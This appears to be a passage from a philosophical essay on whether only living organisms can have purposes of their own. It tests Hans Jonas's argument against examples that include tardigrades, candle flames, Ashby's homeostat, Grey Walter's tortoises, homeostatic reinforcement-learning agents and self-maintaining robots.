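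Jonas can concede that organisms sometimes pause and still distinguish them from machines. A drop of water restarts a dried tardigrade much as a switch starts a machine, but from then on the tardigrade has to feed and repair itself. Many tardigrade species also survive drying only if it happens slowly enough for them to prepare, whereas a technician can switch off a torpedo on the bench at any time without harming it. So an organism's existence depends on its activity whenever it is active, though it presumably cares about nothing while paused.

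Boden also distinguishes three senses of "metabolism", which help show how demanding Jonas's requirement is. In the weakest sense, a thing metabolizes if it depends on energy to exist. Computer programs that copy themselves and compete for memory meet this condition, because they disappear if the computer loses power. This complicates Jonas's remark that machines exist at rest, since a running program stops existing when the computer is switched off, even though the computer remains.

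In her second sense of metabolism, a thing powers its behaviour from its own limited supply of energy, but its body is already built. A robot that returns to recharge its battery is an example. In the third sense, which she thinks is what biologists normally mean, the thing also uses energy and matter to build and maintain its body. That requires closely linked chemical processes, with ways to store energy and remove waste. Jonas plainly means the third sense.

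Boden concludes that metabolism in the third sense is necessary for life, and that purely virtual creatures are therefore not alive. She doesn't rule out artificial life based on an unfamiliar chemistry. Her conclusion supports Jonas on what living things are, but it doesn't establish that only living things have purposes. That claim needs a further argument, and the example of a candle flame shows why Jonas cannot base it only on the need to keep going.

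### A candle flame

A candle flame keeps its shape while the matter in it constantly changes, and it goes out if it stops taking in wax and oxygen. This dependence on constant intake makes it more like an active animal than a dried tardigrade is, but hardly anyone thinks that a flame wants wax.

The third premise gives only a necessary condition for caring, so the flame does not refute it. But Jonas also tries to explain why organisms have concerns by appealing to their dependence on their own activity. The flame also depends on its own activity but has no concerns, so organisms must have something else as well.

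In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo located the difference in what a system does before it reaches the limits of its survival. He was trying to repair the theory of autopoiesis, which holds that a system either produces itself or does not. That theory can distinguish the living from the dead, but it gives no meaning to doing better or worse while alive. Maturana and Varela did not want it to, and Boden reports that they denied that processes within a living body really have functions, reserving the word "function" for things people design.

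Di Paolo added a condition he called adaptivity. An adaptive system responds differently depending on whether its present course leads towards the limits of its survival or away from them, and it changes course in time. Suppose a cell has 100 units of energy in store and dies when it has none. Where it is now, it uses 10 units an hour and takes in 6, so it loses 4 an hour and has

100 / 4 = 25 hours

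to live. A cell that carries on regardless stays alive for all of those hours, and by the all-or-nothing standard there is nothing wrong until the end. An adaptive cell might respond to the decline after 15 hours, with 40 units left, and swim somewhere else. The poor spot is bad for this cell well before it dies, and the cell's own behaviour marks it as bad.

A flame also changes as its wax runs out. It shrinks, which makes the remaining wax last a little longer. But the shortage shrinks the flame directly, as the side of a bowl pushes a ball back towards the middle. The flame cannot detect the shortage and act on it.

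| Case | Ceases to exist if its activity stops | Acts to keep away from that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | no | no |
| Candle flame | yes | no |
| Dried tardigrade | no | no |
| Active tardigrade | yes | yes |

Adaptivity looks much like negative feedback. The cell in the example responds to a falling supply of energy roughly as steering gear responds to an error in a ship's heading. But the steering gear maintains a course that someone chose, and it would be no worse off with a different one. The cell keeps its energy above the level at which it would die. Nobody chose that level, and if the cell falls to it, the system that makes the corrections no longer exists.

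Real bacteria only partly fit the example. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, swims towards some chemicals it cannot use and ignores others that it can. It steers by receptors for particular substances rather than by its own condition, much as an acoustic torpedo steers by noise. Natural selection made the receptors a good guide to food. If adaptivity means that the organism itself responds to a threat to its survival, this behaviour hardly qualifies. Other bacteria steer by their own energy levels, which is much closer to what Di Paolo meant.

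Sachs answers Jonas by pointing to the mutual dependence of an organism's parts, which is also a loop of this general kind. Sachs agrees with Jonas that the loop in a torpedo cannot explain purpose, because it only passes signals around a structure that already exists. The loop in an organism maintains the organism itself, and Sachs argues that this explains both halves of "needful freedom". The organism has freedom because the loop protects it against many changes in its surroundings, and it has needs because the loop cannot run without energy from outside. This seems to explain need causally, but it is less clear that it explains concern. Sachs admits in a note that adding more of these mutual dependencies may not fully explain what separates an organism from something like a flame.

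### Purposes without metabolism

If self-maintenance is what matters, a system might maintain something other than a body, a possibility Di Paolo raised in his review. He thought Jonas had made a firm case that metabolism gives rise to values, but had relied on intuition when he suggested that new forms of life bring their own values. Jonas never explained whether an animal's interest in sex or its offspring derives from metabolism, or whether such values could outrank survival. Di Paolo saw that the answer would also bear on whether an artificial system must metabolize to have purposes, or whether values could arise in another way.

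Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, suggest that habits are another way to have needs and concerns. They compare a habit to a river, which deepens its bed as it flows and so is more likely to flow the same way again. Repeating an action strengthens the connections in the brain and body that produce it, and the habit lasts only as long as the person keeps acting on it. They say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but that a person's habits depend on one another, so an action can support or damage the way of life it belongs to.

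Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as forming something like a hierarchy. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. Finding none in the refrigerator, the guest tries the pantry, then a shop, then a café. Getting the drink serves further aims, such as feeling at ease among friends, and the highest aim is to maintain the whole web of habits that makes up the person's identity. If one means fails, the guest tries another or gives up that goal for the sake of a higher one. When a machine misses a goal that its designers gave it, Barandiaran and Rama say, the failure typically has no such consequences for the machine, which may do no more than stop and record it.

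They apply the account to a well-known infant mistake. An experimenter hides a toy in place A, and an infant of eight to twelve months finds it. The two repeat this at least three times. Then the experimenter hides the toy in place B while the infant watches, and after a delay of a few seconds the infant reaches for A again. Infants do significantly better if they stand for the new search instead of sitting, which suggests that the mistake is related to bodily habit. After failing, infants look at the adults around them more, and some then try B.

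Barandiaran and Rama say that the infant's habit of reaching towards A conflicts with the aim of getting the toy. The infant fails by the standard of that aim, which nobody designed and which has no obvious connection with survival. This is plausibly a purpose with its own standard of success, and the description applies whether or not the infant's cells are short of energy.

But the infant's cells are still metabolizing, and a living body sustains all the habits in these examples. Barandiaran and Rama leave aside how biological norms carry over into the norms of action. Their examples show that a purpose need not be about metabolism, but not that a being without metabolism could have one. Smoking, for example, sustains itself as a habit while it damages the body, so the two kinds of self-maintenance can conflict, but the habit still ends when the smoker dies.

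The proposal also inherits a problem from Jonas. The Kaiten pilot's death ended his habits along with his metabolism, so putting habit maintenance at the top of the hierarchy explains his choice no better than putting survival there. Many things also maintain themselves in a loose sense. Boden notes that the general definition of autopoiesis can apply to businesses and whole societies. If any pattern that keeps itself going could have purposes, far more things would have them than most people would accept.

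### The strongest version of the premise

The third premise is most defensible when it combines Jonas's idea of precariousness with Di Paolo's adaptivity. A being can care about something only if, while it is active, its own activity keeps it in existence and responds to threats to that existence. This condition is compatible with the pilot dying for his country and the tardigrade spending thirty years in a freezer. It also explains why the flame wants nothing, since a flame sustains itself but does not respond to threats to its existence.

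The condition does not mention metabolism. Every known organism meets it by metabolizing, but Jonas cared about metabolism because it makes existence a task. Anything else that did so should serve equally well, unless the chemistry matters for some further reason. Requiring metabolism would make the fourth premise easy to defend, since no torpedo rebuilds itself from its fuel, but it would come close to assuming that machines cannot have purposes. Without that requirement, Jonas has to show for each kind of machine that it does not keep itself going in the relevant way, which is easy to do for the torpedo.

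Even in this form the premise may be too strong. A pianist who discovered that she had become indestructible, and no longer needed food or bodily repair, would presumably still want to play a slow movement well. Jonas could say that her love of music grew out of a life she could once have lost. But then her purposes would depend on her past, whereas he distinguishes the animal from the torpedo by how each exists now.

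He could also say that she can still lose her skill or her audience. That is true, but it reduces the premise to the claim that a being who cares about something can be disappointed. A machine would not have to be at risk of ceasing to exist to meet that condition.

Nobody has met such a pianist, and every being that we confidently credit with purposes can die. This supports the premise, but less than it might seem to, because all those beings also consist of cells and have evolved ancestors, and the same evidence would equally support making either of those a condition for having purposes. Jonas explains well how some things can become good or bad for a being without anyone assigning them a value. To exclude machines, he also needs this to be the only possible explanation, and for that he relies largely on the absence of any other example.

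## How purpose in other beings is known

Whether only organisms have purposes of their own depends partly on how we could recognize purpose in anything else. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to recognize it from the outside. Jonas thought this ignored the one case each of us knows from the inside, our own. He made this objection to the cyberneticians in 1953, and elsewhere he used this inside knowledge as the basis for an account of how we know that anything is alive.

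### Northrop's theory of theories

Jonas accuses the cyberneticians of making an exception for themselves. They explain human behavior by feedback, but they defend that explanation with reasons and expect their readers to judge those reasons. His example is F. S. C. Northrop, a Yale philosopher who took part in the early conferences on cybernetics and gave a neurological account of how theories arise. Northrop's account is itself a theory, so it should apply to itself. If nerve impulses fully explain why he believes it, the account seems no better founded than a rival theory produced by impulses in someone else's head. If he believes it because the evidence supports it, the account has apparently left out the most important explanation.

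The main reply is that a belief can have both a cause and a reason. Suppose someone works out that 17 times 6 is 102 by adding 60 and 42. A physiologist could in principle trace the activity in the person's brain from the question to the answer. This wouldn't show that the person had no reason for the answer, because the activity may be the adding. A causal account casts doubt on a belief only if it shows that the person would have held it whether or not it was true. A hypnotist's instruction to answer "102" to every arithmetic question would be such a cause, since the person would also say "102" for 17 times 7.

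A researcher who drops a theory after a failed prediction is using feedback to correct an error, and a cybernetician can describe his own work that way without contradiction. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster and others developed second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in what it describes. The charge that cyberneticians exempt themselves from their own account may fit how some of them wrote, but it doesn't refute their theory.

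Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct a related argument from Jonas's later work that this reply does not refute. Someone who argues that nothing has purposes is trying to convince other people, and so has a purpose. A materialist could call the trying an illusion, but would then have to say that nobody ever really means to tell anyone anything. Comparing purpose to an optical illusion doesn't help much either. A person can show that two lines only look unequal by measuring them, but anyone who tries to show that purpose is an illusion has a purpose in doing so.

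This argument applies to few cyberneticians, because Rosenblueth and colleagues never denied that people have purposes. It still supports Jonas's smaller point that outward behaviour isn't the only evidence of purpose. But we can't use it to work out which other things have purposes, or even who is arguing, since a loudspeaker that plays the words "nothing has purposes" isn't contradicting itself.

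### A God who knows only mathematics

Jonas moves from people to other organisms by imagining an observer without our inside knowledge. His essay "Is God a Mathematician?" takes up the physicist James Jeans's remark that the universe looks like the work of a pure mathematician. Such a God would know where every particle is and how it will move. Where we see a dog, he would see particles arrive as food and air, stay for a while and leave. To him, the dog would be one thing only in the way a wave on a lake is. The wave looks like one thing travelling, but the water mostly moves up and down.

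In passages that Sachs quotes, Jonas says that a mathematician God would have to treat the organism's unity as a fiction. We can say more because, "being living bodies ourselves, we happen to have inside knowledge". Jonas concludes that "life can be known only by life", and that a God who missed something so evident to us would not understand the world he had made.

The thought experiment does not distinguish between two things that the God might miss. One is that the dog is a single, self-maintaining individual, which a God who knew every particle could discover. He could work out that if the membrane of one of the dog's cells tore, processes inside the cell would make the material to mend it. He would find nothing comparable in the wave. Sachs explains the unity of organisms by roughly this mutual dependence of parts, which can be found without knowledge from the inside. Sachs therefore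 advises enactivists to base their scientific work on that account, and leaves open whether Jonas's appeal to experience still has a place in a broader philosophy of nature.

The other thing is experience. As Hverven and Netland point out, the God would know all the physics and chemistry of an eye without knowing sight as we have it. The philosopher Frank Jackson made a similar argument in 1982 about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. A common reply is that Mary gets a new way of knowing a fact she already knew when she first sees red. If that is right, the God may already know the dog's purposes and lack only our way of knowing them.

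Jonas also has to extend his argument from dogs to single cells, and for this he relies on Darwin. Humans descend from other organisms by small steps, so anyone who thinks that purposes begin with humans has to explain a sudden leap. Hverven and Netland consider this a shift in the burden of proof, which seems fair for apes and dogs. The argument is much weaker for bacteria, because a trait can evolve gradually from ancestors that lacked it entirely, as bones did.

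### The charge of anthropomorphism

Enactivists took up Jonas to fill a gap in their theory. Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, describes how their founding book, *The Embodied Mind* (1991), illustrated the beginnings of mind with a computer simulation called Bittorio. It was a string of cells, each either 0 or 1, that changed its pattern when it met 0s and 1s in random surroundings. The book called this a minimal kind of interpretation. Kee thinks Bittorio lacked too much for this to count as interpretation, including feeling, a sense of time and flexibility in its responses.

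Since Kant, philosophers had usually treated purposes in organisms as something the observer adds. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) turned to the living body and argued that these purposes are real, and that we know this through our own wish to go on existing.

The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected that Jonas starts from what we know about ourselves and extends it to all life, which they called antiscientific anthropomorphism. According to Sachs, they allow that science might one day explain how purposes arise in organisms, but they object to purposes that "receive no further explanation in terms of structure, function, or dynamics", which they think Jonas and his followers assume.

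Hverven and Netland answer that modern science leaves purposes out of its explanations as a rule of method, so it can't have discovered that there are none. Someone who searches a beach with a metal detector and finds nothing has not shown that there is no driftwood. This is a good answer to the claim that science has refuted purposes in nature, but a weaker one to the demand for an explanation. Hverven and Netland acknowledge that the success of science without purposes puts pressure on Jonas to show why we need them. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, a commentary on the dispute, replies that enactivists do try to justify their claims about purpose scientifically. If they succeed, they need Jonas's appeal to our own experience less.

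Another commentary, *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, argues that the word "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward's own position is open to the same accusation. Using what we know of ourselves as a clue is certainly different from assuming that other creatures are like us. Kee quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who defends a "critical anthropomorphism" and suspects that its opponents are uncomfortable with the idea that humans are animals. His defence is reasonable for chimpanzees but helps little with bacteria.

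### The lizard by the roadside

The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras accuses Jonas of projection. He reads Jonas as starting with metabolism, which anyone can describe from outside, and then adding an inner life that nothing in the process justifies. Hverven and Netland think Barbaras has the order wrong. In a 1969 essay, Jonas denies that we know other minds by analogy with our own, and says that we come to know our own minds only through dealing with others.

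Hverven and Netland find Jonas's best examples in *Organism and Freedom*, a book he wrote more than a decade before *The Phenomenon of Life* but could not get published. If we are unsure whether an accident victim is alive, we look for breath and a heartbeat. We may tickle a motionless lizard with a grass stalk to see whether it moves, or watch a sapling for some days to see whether it grows. They argue that in such encounters we meet the other creature as a living thing before we have any theory of metabolism.

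The tests are sensible, but they rely on outward behaviour, much as Rosenblueth and colleagues did. They also show only whether the lizard is alive, so Jonas still needs the claim that whatever is alive has purposes. Hverven and Netland admit in a note that Jonas describes the lizard differently a few pages later. There he writes that we see it move but don't see it feel the touch, and that we know about feeling from ourselves, which is close to what Barbaras accused him of.

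First impressions of life can also be wrong. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a box. They asked 34 of them simply to say what happened, and 33 described the shapes as people or animals. Kee agrees with Jonas's defenders that we usually see that another animal has a mind without inferring it, but adds that such perception is fallible and that we should check it with slower reasoning.

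Hverven and Netland object that Jonas treats the human being as the most complete thing we know, and understands an animal as a human with something taken away and a plant as a human with even more taken away. An eagle's flight gives it a freedom that people get only a faint idea of from hang-gliding, so it can't be understood as human walking with something missing. Such a scale measures how closely a creature resembles us, so a creature with strong purposes very unlike ours would rank low.

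### Starting from the chimpanzee

Kee would use descriptions of experience from within only for beings that feel. Enactivists in the tradition of Weber and Varela deny that single cells are sentient, yet they write of a cell's "perspective", a term philosophers developed for beings with experiences. They may be right that biology needs concepts that chemistry lacks, because some conditions are better for a bacterium than others. But Kee argues that chemistry may also need concepts that physics lacks, and that this would not mean a molecule has a point of view.

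Kee proposes to begin with our closest relatives and work outwards. In one of Wolfgang Köhler's experiments, a chimpanzee named Tschego tried many times to reach a banana on the other side of a grille. She gave up and sat quietly until her eyes settled on a small tree lying behind her. Then she broke off a branch and used it to pull the banana in. Kee thinks an observer can't make sense of this without saying that the branch came to mean something new to her.

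If Jonas accepted the proposal, he could no longer claim to know from within that a seedling has a trace of concern, although Kee allows that plants may have purposes without experience, as Aristotle thought. Whether a machine feels anything would also matter more than whether it is alive, and the two questions may have different answers.

### When the method finds nothing

The point about the metal detector applies to Jonas's own method too. Finding nothing is evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found something that was there. In terms of odds,

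odds after = odds before × (chance of finding nothing if it is there) / (chance of finding nothing if it is not)

Suppose the lizard is as likely to be alive as dead, so the odds are 1 to 1, and that a living lizard moves nine times out of ten when tickled, while a dead one never does. If the lizard stays still, the odds that it is alive fall to 1 × 0.1/1, or 1 to 10. Its stillness is strong evidence that it is dead, because a living lizard would probably have moved.

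If we look for purpose by resemblance to our own bodies, we will find none in a machine that bears no resemblance to a living body, whether or not the machine has a purpose of its own. Finding none therefore doesn't change the odds that it has one.

The mathematical God makes this harder for Jonas to resist. An engineer who finds only voltages in a torpedo is in the same position as the God who finds only particles in a dog. If the God's view isn't evidence that the dog lacks purposes, the engineer's view alone shouldn't be evidence that the torpedo lacks them. Jonas faulted the commander for judging the pilot and the homing device from outside, but he has no inside view of the device either.

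Jonas can reply that he has other evidence that the torpedo has no purpose. Engineers can explain the torpedo's every turn by its wiring and its builders' aims, and it can sit in storage for years without needing anything. These are good reasons, but they come from how the torpedo works and from his argument about need, and anyone could give them without appealing to inside knowledge of life.

### Speech as a resemblance

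A language model does resemble us in one striking way, in that it talks. Jonas can't dismiss this as irrelevant, since he held in 1969 that we come to know minds through communication. Some of his critics give language an even larger role. According to Hverven and Netland, Katja Abramova and Villalobos regard living things as essentially machines and think that thoughts about the world enter human life with language. On such a view, speech is a more relevant resemblance than metabolism, although Abramova and Villalobos have in mind people who live and talk together.

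An expression is good evidence of a state only if it depends on that state. A hungry newborn cries before it could have copied the cry from anyone. A language model has learned from text by people who wanted things, so we can expect it to produce sentences such as "I want to finish this" whether or not it wants anything. As with the machine that resembled no living body, the evidence is nearly as likely either way, so it hardly changes the odds that the model wants something. A model's denial that it wants anything is also weak evidence, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves.

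The resemblance is therefore real, but imitation explains most of it. When another person says "I'm thirsty", we already know the words come from a body that dries out like ours. Kee suggests that when a body or its behaviour is very unlike ours, as with a robot or a bacterium, we may have to reason by analogy and also look at the mechanisms behind the behaviour. For a language model, this would mean finding out what its words depend on.

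An experiment can sometimes test an AI agent's claim to need something. Suppose an agent moving customer records writes that it needs permission to use the new database. An engineer could grant the permission and see whether the requests stop, then withdraw it and see whether they return. If they do, the requests depend on something about the agent's situation and are not just a phrase from its training. But the agent needs the permission only to finish a task. This is not a need in Jonas's sense, because being refused permission doesn't threaten the agent's existence, and the agent would have to be built very differently for it to do so.

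## Machines built to keep themselves going

An AI agent that requests access to a database needs it only for its task. But engineers have also built machines that maintain a condition of their own, such as a charged battery or a steady internal state. These machines are a harder test for Jonas than the torpedo, because his argument requires that no machine has an existence of its own to lose. Two kinds were already running in England when he gave his lecture in January 1953, though his essay discusses neither.

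### Ashby's homeostat

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat in 1948. His *Design for a Brain* (1952) defines survival before introducing the machine. Each species has some "essential variables", and an animal survives as long as its behaviour keeps them all within certain limits. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 soon kills him. The essential variables are also linked, so if a rat's pulse stops, its breathing stops and its temperature falls.

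The homeostat has four variables of this kind, the angles of four pivoted magnets. Each magnet sits on an electrical unit that puts out a current proportional to how far the magnet has turned from its central position. The current goes to the other three units and turns their magnets. With some settings of these connections, the magnets return to the centre after a push. With others, each movement causes a larger one and the magnets swing away, like the ship whose steering gear over-corrects.

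Ashby then added a second loop. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from its centre, a relay closes and a rotary switch steps to a new position, which changes the connections. Ashby took the new values from a published table of random numbers. Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A switch keeps stepping while its magnet is far out and stops once a setting brings the magnet back. In one test, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the first new setting restored stability. When he reversed it again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

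Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. When the plane rolls a little, the automatic pilot makes it roll further and persists "to the very end". A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would trigger new settings until one levelled the plane. Unlike a homing torpedo with a reversed rudder, the homeostat changes its behaviour when the effects of its actions change, although it finds the new behaviour by blind trial.

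However, failure does not harm the homeostat. The limit is at 45 degrees because Ashby's relay closes there, and a magnet that stays beyond it does not damage the valves and switches that make the corrections. In the rat, by contrast, the linked variables include everything that keeps the regulating organs working. Ashby wanted to demonstrate a principle of adaptation, and the homeostat did that without being at risk.

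### Grey Walter's tortoises

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter likened the homeostat to a cat by the fire that stirs only when something disturbs it. His own machines, which he called tortoises, moved around. By December 1949 he was showing the first two, Elmer and Elsie, to the press. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland uses surviving notes and circuit diagrams to work out how they behaved.

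Each tortoise had a photocell, two motors and two amplifying valves. In the dark, one motor kept turning the photocell and the front wheel, so the tortoise wandered in loops. A moderate light stopped the turning, and the tortoise drove towards it. If it drifted off course, it lost the light and the turning began again, which pointed it back towards the light. A very bright light made it veer away.

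Walter used this last reaction for recharging. He built a hutch with a charger and a 20-watt lamp, which repelled a tortoise with a full battery. As the battery ran down, the tortoise's amplifiers weakened, so it responded to the lamp as it would to a moderate light and drove in. The charger then held it until the battery was full, when the lamp repelled it again.

A low battery changed the tortoise's behaviour directly, without any part of the tortoise measuring the charge, much as a shortage of wax shrinks a candle flame. The change was useful only because Walter had put a charger beside the lamp. After the lamp set the hutch on fire, the replacement hutch had a lamp but no charger, so a tortoise with a weak battery would have driven in without being able to recharge.

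The scheme may also never have worked well. Holland found no record of a complete cycle, and Walter admitted that most tortoises, if left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside". But a tortoise with a flat battery has not perished, because it is still intact. One from a batch built in 1951 is in the Science Museum in London, and in 1996 it served as the model for two working replicas. A tortoise, like a torpedo, therefore continues to exist when it is at rest.

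### Di Paolo's robots

Before Di Paolo added adaptivity to the theory of autopoiesis, he applied Ashby's idea to a simulated robot in work published in 2000. The robot had two wheels, two light sensors and a small neural network. He used artificial evolution, which scores many random controllers, keeps the best and varies them. Controllers scored well if the robot approached a series of lights and its artificial neurons kept their activity within a set range. A neuron's connections changed only while its activity was outside that range.

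Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, a change that had never occurred during the robots' evolution. At first the robots turned away from the lights. But the swap disrupted their neurons, which caused the connections to change, and some robots eventually approached lights again. People who wear goggles that reverse left and right can also learn to get around after several days.

The robots recovered because evolution had linked stable neural activity to approaching lights. A controller that did not approach lights would keep changing until it did, and then settle. These robots are closer to Jonas's picture of an organism than the homeostat is, because their interactions with the world affect their internal stability, which in turn affects how they interact with the world.

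Di Paolo still denied that the robots had purposes of their own. His scoring linked stability to light, and he could have linked stability to avoiding lights instead. The robots' existence also didn't depend on their neurons settling.

Ten years later, in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) returned to these experiments and asked what could make a robot's interactions with the world meaningful to the robot. His answer starts from the claim that a system is one thing only if it is autonomous, meaning that its processes depend on one another in a closed network. He also considers whether habits could form such a network beyond the living body.

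### Reward as a fall in drive

In CoinRun, the programmers attached the reward to a coin. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, instead calculates the reward from the agent's inner state. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, set out the theory. The drive is the distance between the present state and a set point, and the reward is the fall in drive:

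drive = |set point − level|

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 3.

| Level before | Drive before | Level after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | +3 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 0 | +3 |
| 9 | 1 | 12 | 2 | −1 |

The same meal is good for a hungry agent and bad for one that is nearly full. If the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, the reward is also larger for a hungrier agent. With a set point of 10 and a meal that adds 3, the reward is 36 − 9 = 27 at level 4, 9 − 0 = 9 at level 7, and 1 − 4 = −3 at level 9.

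An agent that learns from such rewards can also act before anything goes wrong. In one simulation, a bell rang before a spell of cold. The agent learned to shiver at the bell, which warmed it slightly above its set point, so the cold did less harm when it came. Yoshida and colleagues explain that an agent that maximizes its rewards over time, with later ones counting for less, also minimizes its total deviation from the set point.

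This partly answers the complaint that CoinRun's programmers could have attached their reward to anything. Once the set point is fixed, the agent's own condition determines the value of a meal. But programmers still choose the set point. If they change it from 10 to 4, the meal at level 4 brings a reward of −3 instead of 3.

They also decide how much the inner state counts. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of machines that regulate inner states, gives a formula for combining it with a task:

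reward = task reward − *λ* × cost of leaving the preferred range

An engineer can remove the agent's hunger by setting *λ* to 0. Candia-Rivera says that robots of this general kind act "without genuine concern" because their designers impose their objectives. Taken alone, that reason is too strong. It would also imply that collies herd without genuine concern, because shepherds imposed herding on them.

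A better reason is that a drive is different from a need. In 1951 the physiologists Anand and Brobeck reported that rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, stopped eating and starved. The damage had in effect set their *λ* for food to 0, but they still needed food as much as before. If an agent's energy level affects only its reward, then an agent with *λ* at 0 has neither a drive nor a need.

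### Simulated hunger that does harm

Some recent agents can lose the ability to maintain themselves. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) requires an agent to be vulnerable, meaning that a poor inner state makes it harder for the agent to look after that state. In one of the paper's simulations, two agents gather food on an open field. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it, and the run ends if either agent falls below −1. Each step uses 0.001 of energy, so the partner has about 300 steps to reach an agent at −0.7. Rare accidents also drop an agent's energy straight to −0.7.

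They mainly wanted to know when such agents help each other, and they studied this first in a simpler game. One agent, the possessor, has all the food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot act. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. They compared four versions of the possessor, training each 20 times.

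| Version | Observes the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts as its own | Keeps both alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no |
| Cognitive empathy | yes | no | no |
| Affective empathy | no | yes, at half weight | yes |
| Full empathy | yes | yes, at half weight | yes |

Knowing that its partner was starving made no difference to the agent holding the food unless the partner's drive also entered into its own. An agent with only affective empathy could not see when its partner needed food, so it passed food very often. An agent with full empathy was more likely to pass food when the partner needed it. In the open field, too, agents learned to help only when their drives were coupled.

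A possessor that always eats lets its partner starve, which ends the run for both. It would last longer if it passed some of the food, but its reward depends on its energy level, which the end of the run does not change. It is acting to keep that level high, which in this game is not the same as acting to stay in existence.

*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has several needs and cannot sense them all well at once. It moves on a grid of 36 squares, two with food and two with water. The agent dies if it goes too long without either food or water, and a trial lasts at most 60 steps. It also needs air, which runs down on the water squares, but a lack of air cannot kill it. A fourth signal carries no information and serves as a control.

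The agent reads its own body through noisy signals. One version read all four correctly 65% of the time. Another read whichever need it judged most urgent correctly 90% of the time and the others only about 57%, so the total accuracy was the same:

4 × 0.65 = 0.90 + 3 × 0.567 = 2.60 (rounded)

Across 11 layouts, the version with equal accuracy survived 19.9% of trials, and the version that attended to the most urgent need survived 41.4%. A third version, which attended to the least urgent need, did worse than both. Even a planner that knew exactly how the grid worked survived only about 66% of trials, so the task was hard.

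The more successful agent comes close to what Di Paolo meant by adaptivity, since it monitors how near it is to several limits and acts on the nearest. But death ended only the trial and did not destroy the system doing the regulating. Each agent went through 100 trials in a row and kept what it had learned, so an agent that died of thirst in the tenth trial began the eleventh with a replenished body and everything it had learned about the water.

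### Bodies that can tear

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots vulnerable bodies, so that they would face a physical risk. Designers usually protect robots by making them tougher. Man and Damasio instead suggested soft materials with sensors spread through them, which can register a slight stretch, a strong pull or a tear. The robot would learn to keep its body in working order. They hoped that its signals about its own condition could then play the part that feelings play in animals.

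In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) takes up the question of whose goals a machine pursues. Sims imagines a machine that recognizes threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. It carries out its designer's task even while a dog destroys it. Sims thinks a task can be a machine's own only if the machine has "self-concern", a tendency to bring about states in which it can go on maintaining itself. This is less than most people would mean by concern, because the machine need not have beliefs or desires about itself.

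Sims also lists features of living things that support self-concern, including a degree of "common fate" among their parts. If a person's kidneys fail, the heart and brain soon follow, whereas a broken steering motor in a robot tortoise does not damage the photocell. A soft robot's parts could share more of a common fate if the sensors and circuits it used to avoid damage were in the same skin that the damage would tear.

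The main advantage of Man and Damasio's proposal seems to be that a torn sensor stops working whether or not anybody wrote a rule for it, while simulated energy runs out only because a programmer wrote rules for that and for what happens next. But they described a kind of machine that could be built, and their argument shows at most what such a machine would have at stake.

### Bodies that take in parts

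Jonas's organisms also rebuild themselves. In July 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues described what they called "robot metabolism". Their robots are built from motorized bars that can lengthen and shorten, each with its own battery and magnets at both ends. The bars can crawl together, join into flat shapes and fold up into three-dimensional ones. A tetrahedral robot made of six bars picked up a seventh, used it like a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. A robot can also drop a broken bar and take in another.

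Calling this "metabolism" overstates what the robots do. A cell breaks food down and builds its own molecules from the pieces, while these robots take in finished bars that people made. The difference is one of degree. Humans cannot make nine of the twenty amino acids in their proteins and have to eat them ready-made. Some sea slugs eat anemones or their relatives and move the stinging cells, still working, into their own skin for defence. But even these slugs make nearly all the rest of their bodies, while the robots make none of their parts.

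The tetrahedron would have continued to exist without its seventh bar, though it would have moved more slowly. These robots can rebuild themselves but have no pressing reason to. Man and Damasio's robot would have a reason to protect itself but little ability to renew itself.

### Four questions

We can grade these machines by asking four questions. Does the machine's activity regulate some variable? Does failure damage the part that does the regulating? Does the machine make its own parts? Did it set its own limits? The last row shows a bacterium for comparison.

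| Case | Defends a variable | Failure damages the regulator | Makes its parts | Sets its limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | yes | no | no | no |
| Tortoise | battery, indirectly | stops it without damage | no | no |
| Di Paolo's robots | yes | no | no | no |
| Yoshida and Man's agents on the field | yes | stops them moving | no | no |
| Grimbly and colleagues' forager | yes | ends the trial only | no | no |
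| Man and Damasio's soft robot (proposed) | yes | yes | no | its material does |
| Robots made of bars | no | not in the demonstration | takes them in finished | no |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes | its chemistry does |

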